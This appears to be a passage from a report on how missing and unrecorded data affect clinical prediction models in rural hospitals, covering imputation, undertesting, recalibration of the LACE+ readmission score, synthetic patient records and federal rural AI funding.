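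The researchers filled every gap to make a complete dataset, then deleted values from it. They used five deletion mechanisms, from completely random to strongly dependent on the missing values, and three amounts of missing data, averaging about 10%, 18% and 36%. They repeated each combination 20 times, producing 300 datasets. The models predicted whether a child would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later and, separately, the child's blood pressure four hours later.

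Carrying the last value forward recovered the deleted numbers most accurately. Its mean squared error, in standardized units, was on average 0.41 lower than that of mean imputation. Random forest imputation, which uses a large set of decision trees, improved on mean imputation by 0.33, a penalized regression by 0.26 and a Bayesian method by 0.22.

The gains in prediction were much smaller. Carrying values forward beat the other imputation methods by an average of 1.28% across the performance measures (range −0.07% to 7.2%). Multiple imputation by random forest had the best AUC for the ventilator outcome at the two lower amounts of missing data. Gradient boosted trees, which can take missing values as input, also did reasonably well without imputation.

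The design favoured carrying values forward, because the researchers had filled many of the original gaps by drawing a straight line between the measurements on either side. The method still performed best when they checked values that had never been missing. A stronger reason for caution is that intensive care staff take measurements frequently. A child's last reading is often still a good guide four hours later, whereas the last result for Ruth, the invented patient whose clinic never tested her blood sugar, might be several years old. Digitale and colleagues themselves contrast their data with primary care, where visits can be months or years apart.

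The amount of missing data affected performance more than the mechanism behind it did. The researchers suggest that repeated measurements may explain this, so the finding may not hold for a patient with one visit. They also left out missingness indicators, citing concerns that these fail when clinical practice changes.

### When a missing test changes its meaning

Neither team tried its methods in a rural hospital, so the following example of what could go wrong there is invented. A city hospital trains a model on 1,000 patients to predict deterioration from lactate alone. Its doctors test 400 of them. Of the 300 with a normal result, 15 deteriorate (5%), and of the 100 with a high result, 25 deteriorate (25%). Of the 600 patients without a test, 6 deteriorate (1%).

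A rural hospital with no evening laboratory then adopts the model. The hospital tests 200 of its 1,000 patients, and 20 of these deteriorate, as expected from their results. Of the 800 untested patients, 40 (5%) deteriorate.

| Handling of missing lactate | Predicted cases, 600 untested city patients | Predicted cases, 800 untested rural patients |
|---|---|---|
| Missingness indicator | 6 | 8 |
| Imputation with a normal value | 14 | 19 |
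| Imputation with random draws from tested patients | 28 | 37 |
| Indicator, with a new intercept for the rural hospital | – | 20 |
| Indicator, with its weight re-estimated at the rural hospital | – | 40 |
| **Actual cases** | **6** | **40** |

With an indicator, the model learns that untested patients have a 1% risk, which is correct in the city but predicts only a fifth of the rural cases. Normal-value imputation causes a smaller error of the same kind. It groups the 600 untested city patients with the 300 who had normal results, and that group's overall risk is 2.3%.

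Filling in missing results with random draws hides which patients were untested, so the model gives these patients the average risk in the training data, 4.6%. Its prediction of 37 cases among untested rural patients is close to the true number only by chance, because it would be the same if 10 or 100 of them had deteriorated. In the city, the same model predicts 28 cases among untested patients when there are 6, which would cause many false alarms.

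Local recalibration can hide the problem. Before recalibration, the model with an indicator predicts 28 cases in the whole rural hospital, and 60 occur. A new intercept multiplies everyone's odds by about 2.5 and brings the predicted total to 60. The model now predicts 20 cases among untested patients, who had 40, and 40 among tested patients, who had 20. The hospital's overall observed-to-expected ratio is 1.0, even though the prediction for each group is wrong by a factor of two.

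Re-estimating the indicator's weight corrects the predicted risk for both groups, but it requires enough local outcome data and still gives all 800 untested patients the same 5% risk. To find the 40 who will deteriorate, the model would need other information, such as blood pressure and breathing rate, or the hospital would have to do more tests.

A more useful indicator would separate tests the doctor thought unnecessary from tests that weren't done because the laboratory was closed. The EHR may not record the reason, since a doctor who knows the laboratory is closed may never place an order. An analyst could often infer it from the patient's time of arrival and the laboratory's hours. If evening patients are otherwise like daytime patients, the analyst can use daytime results to impute their missing values. If people come in the evening only when they are very ill, the imputed values will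 be too low.

Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of change in *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*. Each simulation had 50,000 patients, 15 incomplete risk factors and known true risks. They measured error as the squared difference between predicted and true risk curves over time.

| Method | Error, same pattern of gaps in training and test | Error, different pattern in training |
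|---|---|---|
| Missingness indicators | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| Regression imputation | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| The researchers' new method | 0.158 | 0.163 |

Missingness indicators did better than regression imputation when the pattern of missing values stayed the same and slightly worse when it changed. The new method, a neural network that learns a compressed description of each pattern, lost less accuracy when the pattern changed. However, the differences between methods after the change were no larger than the variation between simulation runs, so they are weak evidence for ranking them.

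Hong and colleagues also trained models on general practice records from London and tested them in North East England. For chronic kidney disease, models using indicators and models using regression imputation both had a C-statistic of 0.762 in the new region. This offers some reassurance that indicators can remain useful in a new region. But both regions were in England, and the study did not separately assess rural practices or places where patients struggle to get tests.

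### Matching development, validation and use

A developer may use one method to handle missing values when building a model and another when validating it, while the hospital uses a third. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, examined which combinations work. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation. The models had two predictors, one of which was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients.

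The right way to handle missing laboratory values depended on whether clinicians would be able to use the model when a value was missing. If the model required complete data, multiple imputation that included the outcome usually worked for both development and validation, but it failed when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself. If the model could be used with missing values, the safest choice was to handle them the same way at every stage. Using a different method for validation usually gave a misleading estimate of how the model would perform in use.

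Part of that second result is true by definition. The researchers measured bias against performance under the method planned for use, so validating with that same method necessarily gave zero bias. The practical advice is still sound, because a hospital needs to know how the model performs under the conditions in which staff will use it.

According to Hong and colleagues, the developers of QRISK3, a British model of heart disease risk, handled missing values with multiple imputation that included the outcome, but in practice the tool fills gaps with averages for the patient's age and sex. Tsvetanova and colleagues say that a tool meant for both complete and incomplete data would ideally have two models, each validated for its own use.

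A rural hospital with no laboratory service in the evening would have to allow missing results, or its night patients would get no prediction. For this, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend regression imputation or pattern submodels, which a hospital can apply without the original training data. However, pattern submodels need many patients, because twelve laboratory measures allow 4,096 combinations of present and missing results, and some combinations will be very rare.

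In *Predicting Hospitalization from a Whole-Person Health Score*, Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026) used pattern submodels, which fit a separate model for each pattern of missing values, on data from 1,000 patients at an academic health system in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. The ten health measures had 18 patterns of missing values, with between 1 and 392 patients in each. The submodels had an AUC of 0.73 on the data used to build them but only 0.63 in cross-validation, which tests a model on patients left out of the fitting. A small rural hospital would probably have even fewer patients per pattern.

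The simulation also assumed that the validation patients came from the population in which clinicians would use the model, and that the predictors related to the outcome in the same way throughout. Validating a model at Duke for use in a rural hospital would violate the first assumption and perhaps the second. A hospital without an intensive care unit could not record the same outcome. When the development and validation data differed only in why values were missing, refitting the imputation on local data reduced the bias but did not remove it.

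### How imputation can help one group and harm another

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, use the term "clinical presence" for the interaction between patients and the health system that determines what enters a record. They describe three ways in which it can leave more gaps for some groups:

- Patients have limited access to good care. The evidence they cite includes effects of urban residence and distance to hospital.
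- Guidelines direct testing towards the people whom earlier research studied.
- Clinicians expect a disease in some groups more than in others, and test accordingly.

Analysts often impute missing values separately for each group, for example by filling rural gaps with the rural average. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that this method, though it seems fairer, is not always better than using an average made up mostly of urban patients. The better choice depends on why the values are missing, which analysts cannot determine from the recorded data.

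Suppose tested rural patients have an average lactate of 3.0 and all tested patients together have an average of 2.1. If rural doctors test only their sickest patients, the untested ones might average 1.8. As an estimate for those untested patients, the rural average is then too high by 1.2 and the overall average by only 0.3. But the recorded results would be identical if the tests were missing because the laboratory was closed. In that case, untested patients might average 3.0, like the tested ones, so the rural average would be exactly right and the overall average too low by 0.9.

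In simulations and in MIMIC-III, a set of intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital, no method of handling missing values consistently reduced the differences between groups. Two methods could perform about equally well overall but favour opposite groups. Jeanselme and colleagues therefore advise developers to try several methods and compare the model's performance for each group. In a review they cite, only 24% of clinical machine-learning papers examined how their handling of missing data affected the conclusions. None of Jeanselme and colleagues' own data came from a rural hospital, so the size of any rural effect is unknown.

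### When untested patients count as healthy

Duke's outcome was death or transfer to intensive care, which a hospital can determine without a laboratory test. Many other models derive their labels from test results. Definitions of sepsis, for instance, often require laboratory results, so a patient without them is labeled as not having sepsis. Imputing the predictors does not correct that label.

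Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, analysed this problem. Let *y* be 1 if a patient has the disease and *t* be 1 if a clinician tests for it. If the test is accurate and untested patients count as negative, the recorded label is

*ỹ* = *y* × *t*.

Ruth's untested diabetes, for example, gives 1 × 0 = 0.

The researchers call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship". The difference can be harmless if one group is healthier and needs fewer tests. Undertesting is more specific and means that people in one group are less likely to get a test than equally ill people in another. The researchers suggest hospital location as one way to group patients.

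Undertesting does not always make a model rank one group less accurately. The researchers found no gap in ranking accuracy when the groups had the same mix of patient characteristics and the same link between those characteristics and disease. When one group had more high-risk patients, undertesting the lower-risk group left a gap in AUC of at most 0.01 in their simulation, because that group had few cases to miss. Undertesting the higher-risk group removed many more true cases from the labels, and the gap grew as testing became rarer.

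In a third simulation, the links between symptoms and disease differed between groups. Gaps appeared if clinicians' decisions to test did not follow each group's real risk, as might happen if they looked for one group's typical symptoms in everyone.

The harmful combination of higher risk and less testing is plausible in rural areas, where Medicare members died more often than their diagnosis codes predicted. These simulations cover only ranking. Missed cases can also make a model understate a group's risk, as in the earlier diabetes example. Clinicians who rely on the model may then order even fewer tests for that group, which would make the next set of labels worse.

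### Evidence of unequal testing

In *Racial differences in laboratory testing*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared the testing of Black and white patients in emergency departments at two teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They paired visits by Black and white patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and triage score, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

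| Testing rate, white minus Black patients (percentage points) | Boston | Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The differences were small, and for troponin they were in the opposite direction. The study cannot show which rate was right for the patients' needs. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues argue that small differences could still matter because so many diagnoses rely on these tests.

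Abu Hussein and colleagues found little inequality in lactate testing among 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis at the same Boston hospital. Black patients had 19% higher odds of being tested on the first day than white patients, and women had 6% fewer repeat tests than men. The paper's patient table lists no missing lactate values for the first day, which is hard to reconcile with an analysis of who got tested that day.

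Neither study compared rural and urban patients. A hospital's laboratory hours could produce much larger differences than those the studies found by race, but the findings on race can't be used to estimate how large.

### Correcting the labels

One possible remedy is to train the model only on patients who had the test. This avoids false zeros but discards most of the data, and the model may not work for the kinds of patients doctors rarely test. Another is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones, but this works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the decision to test and the disease.

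*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes a method based on expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model with those estimates. The method treats disease in untested patients as unknown instead of absent. But the estimates still come from patients who were tested, so the method can learn little about a group that clinicians almost never test.

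None of the hospital studies in Durham, San Francisco, Winston-Salem, Boston and Ann Arbor tested a method in a rural hospital. A rural hospital with limited laboratory hours would be a good place to start. Patients who arrive shortly before and shortly after the laboratory closes are probably about equally ill, but far fewer of the later ones get a test. If the recorded rate of a disease drops sharply at closing time, the missing tests are the most likely reason, and the size of the drop gives a rough estimate of how many cases are missing from the labels.

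## Too few patients to correct a model: a readmission score in rural Tennessee

Correcting a model for a new hospital takes outcome data from that hospital, and a small hospital may have too little. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examines this problem in a Middle Tennessee network with one urban academic hospital and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural communities. All three use LACE+, a score that estimates a patient's risk of dying or returning to hospital unplanned within 30 days of discharge.

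The researchers took the highest score from each admission between August 2021 and December 2024 and checked whether an unplanned readmission followed. They then compared the number of admissions available for recalibration with the number that a published sample-size method required.

| | Urban hospital | Larger satellite | Smaller satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions required | 14,244 | 16,461 | 15,299 |
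| Admissions available, yearly average for 2021–2023 | 42,303 | 3,187 | 905 |
| C-statistic of LACE+ | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The paper's abstract gives the urban requirement as 14,224, which is the lower confidence limit in its table. The shortage at the satellites results partly from recalibrating on one year of data at a time. At 2024 volumes, the larger satellite would collect enough admissions in about three and a half years and the smaller one in almost ten, by which time its patients and treatments might have changed.

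### What LACE+ counts

The letters in LACE stand for length of stay, acuity (whether the admission was urgent), comorbidity and emergency visits in the previous six months. The "plus" version adds age, sex, the hospital's teaching status, current diagnoses and procedures, and recent hospital stays, according to *Association between the LACE+ index and unplanned 30-day hospital readmissions*. Scores run from −15 to 114, and those above 90 count as high risk. One component exists only in Canada, where researchers developed the score. Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues (2021) therefore left it out when they tested LACE+ in Switzerland for *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model*.

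LACE+ counts earlier ED visits, but a hospital can include only the visits it knows about. The developers had data covering the population of Ontario. A hospital that calculates the score from its own EHR usually has only its own network's records and any it receives from outside. In the simpler LACE index, each earlier ED visit adds one point, up to four, according to the Alberta Medical Association's *LACE Index for Hospital Readmission* (2023). If Frank, the invented patient with heart failure, went three times to an ED outside the network, his score could be three points too low.

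The outcome has the same weakness. *Care fragmentation and readmission mortality and length of stay* found that about a quarter of 30-day readmissions in the United States between 2018 and 2020 were to a different hospital. *Care Fragmentation Following Hospitalization for Atrial Fibrillation in the United States* found that, among people treated for an irregular heartbeat, those readmitted elsewhere were more likely to have had their first stay in a small or rural hospital. Some of these patients go to another hospital in the same network, and the two hospitals can share the record. The Tennessee paper does not say whether its data include ED visits or readmissions outside the network.

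The label also leaves out deaths, although LACE+ predicts death or readmission. Staples, Wiksyk and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of the modified LACE+, LACE+, and LACE scores*, found that 8.7% of 368,154 patients in British Columbia were urgently readmitted within 30 days and 9.95% were either readmitted or died. At those rates, a perfect prediction of the combined outcome would overstate readmissions alone by about 14%. Tested on population-wide data against the full outcome, LACE+ had excellent calibration and a C-statistic of 0.68. This shows how the score can perform with good records, though in the country where it was developed.

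### How Platt scaling corrects a prediction

Brown and colleagues recalibrated with Platt scaling, a logistic regression that has the model's own prediction as its only input:

log(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the original risk and *p*′ is the corrected one. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the risks stay the same. Lowering *a* reduces every risk, and a value of *b* between 0 and 1 reduces the spread between patients. Suppose a hospital's data give *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.8.

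| Original risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 40% | 30.5% |

The patients stay in the same order of predicted risk, as they did when researchers gave the postpartum model a new intercept, so the C-statistic cannot improve.

The method estimates only two numbers, but *b* is hard to estimate when a model barely separates patients. Its standard error is roughly

SE(*b*) ≈ 1 / (*s* × √(*n* × *r* × (1 − *r*))),

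where *n* is the number of admissions, *r* the readmission rate and *s* the standard deviation of the predictions on the log-odds scale. Assume that *r* is 10% and *s* is 0.47, about the spread of a well-calibrated model with a C-statistic of 0.63. If the correct *b* is 1, the estimate will fall within these ranges 95% of the time:

| Admissions | Range of estimated *b* |
|---|---|
| 905 | 0.54 to 1.46 |
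| 3,187 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| 14,244 | 0.88 to 1.12 |
| 42,303 | 0.93 to 1.07 |

With 905 admissions, recalibration could change a correct 20% risk to 15% or 27% by chance alone, even if it got the hospital's average risk exactly right.

### Whether the satellites really had too few patients

Richard Riley and colleagues designed the published sample size requirement for external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places whose data were not used to build it. A small hospital trying to correct a model faces a slightly different problem. In Riley's method, the analyst chooses how narrow the confidence interval should be for each measure of performance, calculates a sample size for each, and takes the largest. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that their guidance does not focus on the sample needed to update a model.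 A newer method by Riley's group, cited in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026), also covers updating.

Very small samples are still risky. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30%.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested recalibration on simulated patients whose true risks were known. Recalibrating models on 100 local patients made them worse, in one case raising the average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Recalibrating on 500 helped a lot when the original model was poor, in one case cutting the error from 1.9 to 0.8 points. But it added 0.4 to 1.1 points of error to most models developed on 3,000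 patients, which were already fairly accurate. On real data, recalibrating on 500 local patients removed most of the error that arose when the new population differed in how common the outcome was.

The smaller satellite's 905 admissions might therefore be enough to fix a large error in the average risk, but not to fine-tune a model that is nearly right. A hospital in this position could re-estimate only *a* and leave *b* at 1. Brown and colleagues did not report that option.

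### Pooling and copying the Tennessee data

The researchers fitted each correction on one year's data and tested it on the next year's. The urban hospital's correction worked well there, with a calibration intercept of 0.1 and a slope of 1.05, but calibration was worse when the satellites used it. Corrections fitted on each satellite's own data came closer to ideal calibration but varied more.

Pooling all three hospitals' data met the sample-size requirement but gave nearly the same results as the urban correction, because the urban hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the admissions each year. Suppose LACE+ predicted the right number of readmissions at the urban hospital, but the larger satellite had only 80% of the predicted number and the smaller one 60%. If the average prediction were the same at each hospital, the pooled 2022 data would contain 97% of the predicted readmissions. The correction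 would then lower predictions by about 3% at all three hospitals, when the satellites needed reductions of 20% and 40%.

Partial pooling is a compromise between local and pooled corrections. It gives each hospital its own estimate but moves that estimate towards the network average, and it moves small hospitals' estimates further because they are less certain. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* (2026) describes this pattern among kidney centres. Partial pooling would suit a network like the one in Tennessee, but the Tennessee study did not use it.

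Brown and colleagues instead tried oversampling, which draws the same admissions repeatedly until there are enough. The larger satellite needed about five copies of each admission and the smaller one about seventeen. Oversampling produced a good correction at the larger satellite but not at the smaller one. They suspect that so much copying made the smaller satellite's correction overfit.

The success at the larger satellite is harder to explain than the failure. In an ordinary logistic regression, copying every admission the same number of times leaves *a* and *b* unchanged. Suppose 90 of the smaller satellite's 905 patients are readmitted. Seventeen copies of the data contain 1,530 readmissions among 15,385 admissions, which is still 9.9%. The 95% margin of error appears to shrink from 2.0 percentage points to 0.5, although the copies add no information about the hospital. Random copying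 adds a little noise, which can help or harm in a particular year. With only three pairs of years to test, the improvement at the larger satellite may be luck.

### Uneven ranking within a network

Even a perfect recalibration would leave the smaller satellite with a C-statistic of 0.56, barely better than chance. If the average risk were 10%, a well-calibrated score with that C-statistic would give about 95% of patients a predicted risk between 7% and 14%. The score would be little help to staff choosing patients for a follow-up call. This hospital needs better predictors or a different model more than a better correction.

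Rural location alone does not explain the weak ranking, since LACE+ ranked patients better at the larger satellite than at the urban hospital. An earlier study also found uneven performance within one network. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, an EHR company, on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested the model might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, which could include many small rural ones.

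Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that the new version did better on every measure, but its AUC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites. A hospital cannot assume that a result from elsewhere in its network applies to its own patients.

### Synthetic patients

In their second experiment, Brown and colleagues examined whether artificial records could make up for missing patients. They used a public database of intensive-care admissions at 208 US sites in 2014 and 2015 because they did not have all the inputs to LACE+. In each region, they combined hospitals of similar size into four groups. Using 2014 data, they trained a model on the largest hospitals to predict death in intensive care and fitted corrections for every group. They then tested the corrections on 2015 patients.

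They used three kinds of generator:

- A **Gaussian copula** models the distribution of each variable and the correlations between variables, then draws new records from them.
- **CTGAN** trains two neural networks together. One produces artificial patients and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones.
- **TVAE** compresses records into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct them. Decoding new random numbers then gives new patients.

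A hospital could train a generator on its own data, or the main hospital could train one on data from all the hospitals and use it to produce records for a particular site. The researchers also tried filling half the shortfall with synthetic records and half with copies.

They summarized calibration as the distance of the intercept α and slope β from their ideal values of 0 and 1, or √(α² + (β − 1)²). For example, an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.6 give a distance of 0.5. The table covers the four groups of smaller hospitals in the Northeast and South that had too few patients. They had between 1,158 and 3,242 patients and needed between 3,555 and 5,787. The generators in the table used data from all sites.

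| Distance from ideal calibration | Northeast 1 | Northeast 2 | Northeast 3 | South 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main site's correction | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Pooled correction | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.60 | **0.16** |
| Local data | **0.21** | **0.20** | **0.50** | 0.77 |
| Local data, oversampled | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.40 | 1.09 |
| CTGAN | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
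| TVAE | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.70 |

According to the abstract, deep-learning generators (CTGAN and TVAE) were the most effective at improving calibration. The table gives this claim much less support. Real data produced the best result in every column, although the text reports that the mixture of synthetic records and copies did best for the third Northeast group. In the South, CTGAN was the best form of augmentation, at 0.39, but keeping the main site's correction did better, at 0.20.

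In the Northeast, local data reduced the distance by about half or more, even though every group was well short of the requirement. Oversampling gave almost exactly the same results as plain local data, as expected, because it only copies existing records. In the South, local data made calibration much worse, perhaps because the hospitals' patients or practices changed between 2014 and 2015. Pooling worked well there, where the largest hospitals supplied less than half of the data.

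The researchers repeated the experiment with individual hospitals chosen at random, each with at least 500 patients for training. In the printed results, TVAE did best at three of the six smaller sites, but its confidence intervals overlapped those of the best correction from real data each time. According to the text, synthetic data did best at three of the four Southern sites, but in the table it did best only at the fourth.

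None of this tests rural hospitals directly, because the database classifies hospitals by bed count and broad region, and a small hospital may be in a city.

### Other tests of augmentation

Simple methods also did well in later work on small health datasets. In *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues (2026) trained models on samples of 50 and 350 records from 13 datasets. For the model that performed best, adding records sampled with replacement worked about as well as adding synthetic patients. The generators tended to overfit samples this small, so a hospital with too few patients to correct a model may also have too few to train a generator.

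*Augmenting small tabular health data* (Liu, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, reports more encouraging results. Adding synthetic records to seven small datasets raised the AUC by an average of 15.55% in relative terms, and worked better than resampling. The smallest gain was from 0.71 to 0.75 and the largest from 0.51 to 0.73. But the researchers used the records to train whole models and measured only the AUC. Platt scaling cannot change the AUC, so these gains are little evidence of whether synthetic records would help with recalibration.

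Hospitals also need to distinguish two practices called oversampling. Brown and colleagues copied admissions without deliberately changing the readmission rate. Many developers instead copy only patients with the outcome until they make up half of the training data. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested this and two similar methods on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. None generally improved ranking, and they usually worsened calibration. In a hospital where 10% of patients return, for example, raising that share to 50% in the training data multiplies the odds by nine, so a patient with a true risk of 10% could get a prediction of 50%.

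### Copying the gaps

Synthetic records are also limited in rural data because generators learn from existing records, and some rural illness and care was never recorded. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues note that their generators treated a missing category as a valid value, so the generators could reproduce missing entries as readily as diagnoses.

Suppose 120 of the smaller satellite's 905 patients return to hospital within 30 days, but 30 of them go to a hospital outside the network. The satellite records 90 readmissions, a rate of 9.9%, when the true rate is 13.3%. A generator that accurately reproduces the recorded rate while expanding the data to 15,299 admissions will produce about 1,520 readmissions instead of 2,030. Recalibration will then fit the model to the wrong rate, and the larger sample will make that rate look very precise.

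Training the generator on the whole network's data could add readmissions that the satellite missed, but only by making its patients resemble urban ones. Rural patients may return more often than urban patients with the same diagnoses because they can't get a follow-up appointment, and urban records would not contain that pattern. Synthetic data from a good generator can reduce the random error of a small sample, but recovering the 30 missing readmissions takes information from outside the hospital's EHR, such as insurance claims or a phone call to each patient a month after discharge.

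### Finding the cause before recalibrating

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should investigate why a model is miscalibrated before they adjust it. In their main example, Hospital A builds a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, a recalibrated model will soon be wrong even at Hospital B, and the original would have worked better.

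They also describe a case in which the error came from how data were recorded. A prostate cancer model was built from a research trial that asked every participant about family history. Clinics tended to note family history only when it was striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative, so a recorded family history meant a higher risk in clinic data than in the trial. Knowing this helps any hospital that records family history in the same way, unlike a new intercept, which is useful only to the hospital that fitted it.

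Swaminathan and colleagues point out that about 5,000 US hospitals have intensive care units, many with fewer than five beds, so running a separate validation study at each one is unrealistic. With this approach, an explanation found at one rural hospital could guide others that have too few patients to do their own statistical analysis.

If a readmission score predicts more readmissions than are recorded at a rural satellite, the gap could have several causes, each calling for a different response.

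| Cause | Effect of recalibrating | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Good follow-up care keeps patients well | Predictions become more accurate | Recalibrate |
| Patients return to hospitals outside the network | Predictions fall below the true risk | Obtain outside records first |
| Patients who need to return cannot reach a hospital | The score treats unmet need as low risk | Measure illness after discharge directly |
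| The label leaves out deaths | The score stops covering deaths | Add deaths to the label |

Investigating causes also takes staff and data that a small hospital may lack. Swaminathan and colleagues accept this, but argue that even a partial explanation can improve the choice of adjustment. They do not oppose recalibration once someone has looked for the cause. In Tennessee, the first step would be to find out how many satellite patients are readmitted to hospitals outside the network, because every correction the researchers tried assumed the recorded readmissions were correct.

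## AI for rural hospitals: the Rural Health Transformation Program and its evidence base

Small rural hospitals that lack the data to correct a model may soon have more models to check, because the federal government has begun paying for AI in rural care through the Rural Health Transformation Program. Congressional Republicans added this five-year, $50 billion fund to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in 2025. They wanted to ease concern about the act's effects on rural communities, since it will probably reduce Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over a decade, according to KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*.

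In December 2025, CMS announced awards to all 50 states. Kentucky was awarded $212.9 million, according to a reference list from CE Central (2026), a medical education provider. An equal split of the whole fund would give each state $200 million a year. The National Rural Health Association's *Evolving tools* (2026) reports that most states have included AI in their plans, for uses such as pilot projects, staff training and links to electronic health records.

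### What the states plan to buy

Much of the planned AI would handle paperwork, such as writing up visits, coding them for billing and asking insurers to approve treatment. But KFF Health News also found plans for tools that predict illness or guide treatment. The last column below lists weaknesses that three of these plans might have, based on the earlier cases.

| State | Planned use of AI | How gaps in the data could mislead it |
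|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | Detect early signs of chronic disease and behavioral health conditions | People who put off visits have few signs on record |
| New Hampshire | Identify patients at high risk of harm from their medicines | Prescriptions from another health system may be missing |
| Mississippi | Guide ambulance crews' decisions on triage, routing and treatment | Training data from cities may contain few long journeys |

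North Dakota's plan probably depends most on complete records. A tool that searched charts for early signs of diabetes would find almost none in the chart of Ruth, the invented patient with undiagnosed diabetes. Several states want to analyse readings from home monitoring devices as well as charts. Those readings could fill some gaps, but a clinician would first have to see Ruth and give her a device.

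One advantage of Mississippi's tool would be that ambulance crews can measure the pulse and blood pressure of any patient they reach, even one without a doctor. Routing is harder because training data from places where the nearest two hospitals are ten minutes apart contain little information about how an extra hour in an ambulance affects a patient.

KFF Health News describes what these tools would do, but not what the states require of the data used to train them. Brian Whitacre, an economist at Oklahoma State University, says in the university's *Closing the AI divide* (2026) that the program promotes AI without guidelines on what hospitals should use it for or how they should evaluate it. If he is right, the program itself does not require states to ask how many rural patients a developer's data included or how the developer handled people with no recorded diagnosis.

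### What the states will measure

CMS told KFF Health News that it has no reporting requirements specific to AI, though it is preparing a form on which states will report their overall progress and outcomes. Many states' applications mention tracking only how widely hospitals and clinics adopt AI tools. Vermont, for example, requires organizations that receive money for AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits, to report how many clinicians and patients the scribes serve, but not how much time the scribes save.

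Some states describe additional measures. Texas will require organizations to track cost savings, and Wisconsin lists patient outcomes and productivity as possible measures. Connecticut will track how often AI-powered monitoring devices trigger accurate alerts.

Connecticut's measure is useful but leaves out ill patients whose devices send no alert. Suppose 1,000 people wear monitors and 100 of them become seriously ill. The devices send alerts for 50 people, 40 of whom are seriously ill. The program could report that 80% of alerts were correct, even though the devices missed 60 of the 100 ill people, a sensitivity of only 40%. Some of those 60 might live where the internet connection is too slow to send the readings. To count the missed patients, the state would have to follow up everyone with a device, including those who never triggered an alert.

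Abraham Pritzker, a former paramedic who works for a company that tracks health data, suggested measuring whether a tool reduces falls, emergency calls or hospital admissions. These outcomes matter more to patients than whether a clinic adopts the tool, but emergency calls and admissions depend on access to care. If admissions in a county fall from 100 to 80 after a clinic installs a tool, the tool may have helped people stay well, or the local hospital may have closed a ward. A state could better distinguish these explanations by comparing the county with similar ones that did not have the tool and checking for changes in local services.

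### Twenty-six studies in fifteen years

States that want evidence from rural hospitals before they buy AI tools will find little. For *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, Brown and Davis (2025) searched three databases for peer-reviewed studies indexed between January 2010 and April 2025. They screened 2,601 records, read 228 papers in full and kept 26. Twelve of these described data systems or other research infrastructure, and 14 described predictive models. None covered generative AI, the technology behind most scribes and chatbots.

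The 14 predictive studies tested their models in different ways. One study appears twice in this table because it used two methods.

| How the researchers tested the model | Studies |
|---|---|
| On data held back from the same source, including cross-validation | 7 |
| On data from a later period | 3 |
| On data from another place | 1 |
| In a clinical trial | 2 |
| No test of performance | 2 |

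Only one study, on predicting which injured patients need massive blood transfusions, tested a model on patients from a different place. That test is the most relevant to a rural hospital buying a model from elsewhere. Testing a model on data held back from the same source can't reveal a problem that affects the whole source, such as a clinic's missed diagnoses.

Four of the studies dealt with putting a model into use. Two of these examined implementation, one for managing heart disease risk and the other for detecting prediabetes, and both found that limited money and technical resources made adoption difficult. Across all 26 papers, the most common problem was insufficient or unreliable data, reported in 13, while eight mentioned a lack of data science expertise.

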